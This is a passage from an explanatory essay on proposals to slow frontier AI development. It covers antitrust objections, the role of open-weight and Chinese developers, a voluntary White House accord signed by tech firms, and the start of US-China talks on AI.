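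Officials were unsympathetic to the request for a waiver. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson compared the request to digging a moat. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks called it a pretext for a cartel.

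The charge deserves serious attention, because a slowdown could raise profits even if everyone involved were sincere. Each company would save billions on training and have less reason to fear losing customers to a better model. The companies could also agree on standards that were too low. Clubic cites European carmakers that worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for that agreement.

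But antitrust law leaves more room for cooperation on safety than the dispute suggests. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that such cooperation needs no antitrust exemption if it is genuine. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department has also published guidance that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, although this doesn't settle whether they could agree on the pace of development. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the division, goes further and argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

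Companies can avoid most of the problem by asking for a law. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would hurt their rivals. A law that bound every frontier developer would also cover competitors that had not joined a voluntary agreement. Critics would still have reason to examine who wrote it. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. According to the report, one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones.

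### Developers outside the agreement

A pact between the leading American companies would also leave out developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an opinion column, says that more than a third of the text businesses process with AI now goes through open-weight models.

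The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. By these estimates, if the leading companies stopped for a year and the others kept up their pace, the others would catch up within that year.

However, the developers behind the leaders might not keep up that pace. Some of them improve their models by training them on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation, and a pause at the frontier would leave them with less to copy. The trailing developers also have fewer advanced chips. So the lag is best treated as the minimum time the leaders can gain by acting alone.

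Open-weight models pose another problem for any agreement based on capability. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The agreement would have to require testing before publication, in every country with a capable developer.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government has so far relied on companies' promises rather than imposing limits on AI. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed the accord because it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It gives outsiders some assurance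 about how companies behave, but it doesn't limit what they may build, and they face no legal penalty for breaking it.

Trump has also refused to slow AI down. AP reported that he vowed never to "stifle" it, and Townhall's columnist praised the accord as his alternative to the slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. He fears that the US would lose its lead if it held back, so he should be more willing to accept an agreement if it also bound China.

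Talks with China had begun a few days before. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it simply an AI dialogue. In his essay at the end of November, Amodei mentioned only the channel for reporting incidents and the encouragement of further cooperation as progress with China. He wants to keep American restrictions on selling chips to China while the two governments talk. Those restrictions preserve the American lead, but they give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that any limit on AI is meant to keep them behind.

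Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi asks whether he would support a pause that included everybody, a question Amodei's essay doesn't answer.

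A hotline can help rivals avoid a war and get used to talking, though it can't limit an arms race. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up, less than two months before they signed the test ban. They had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958.
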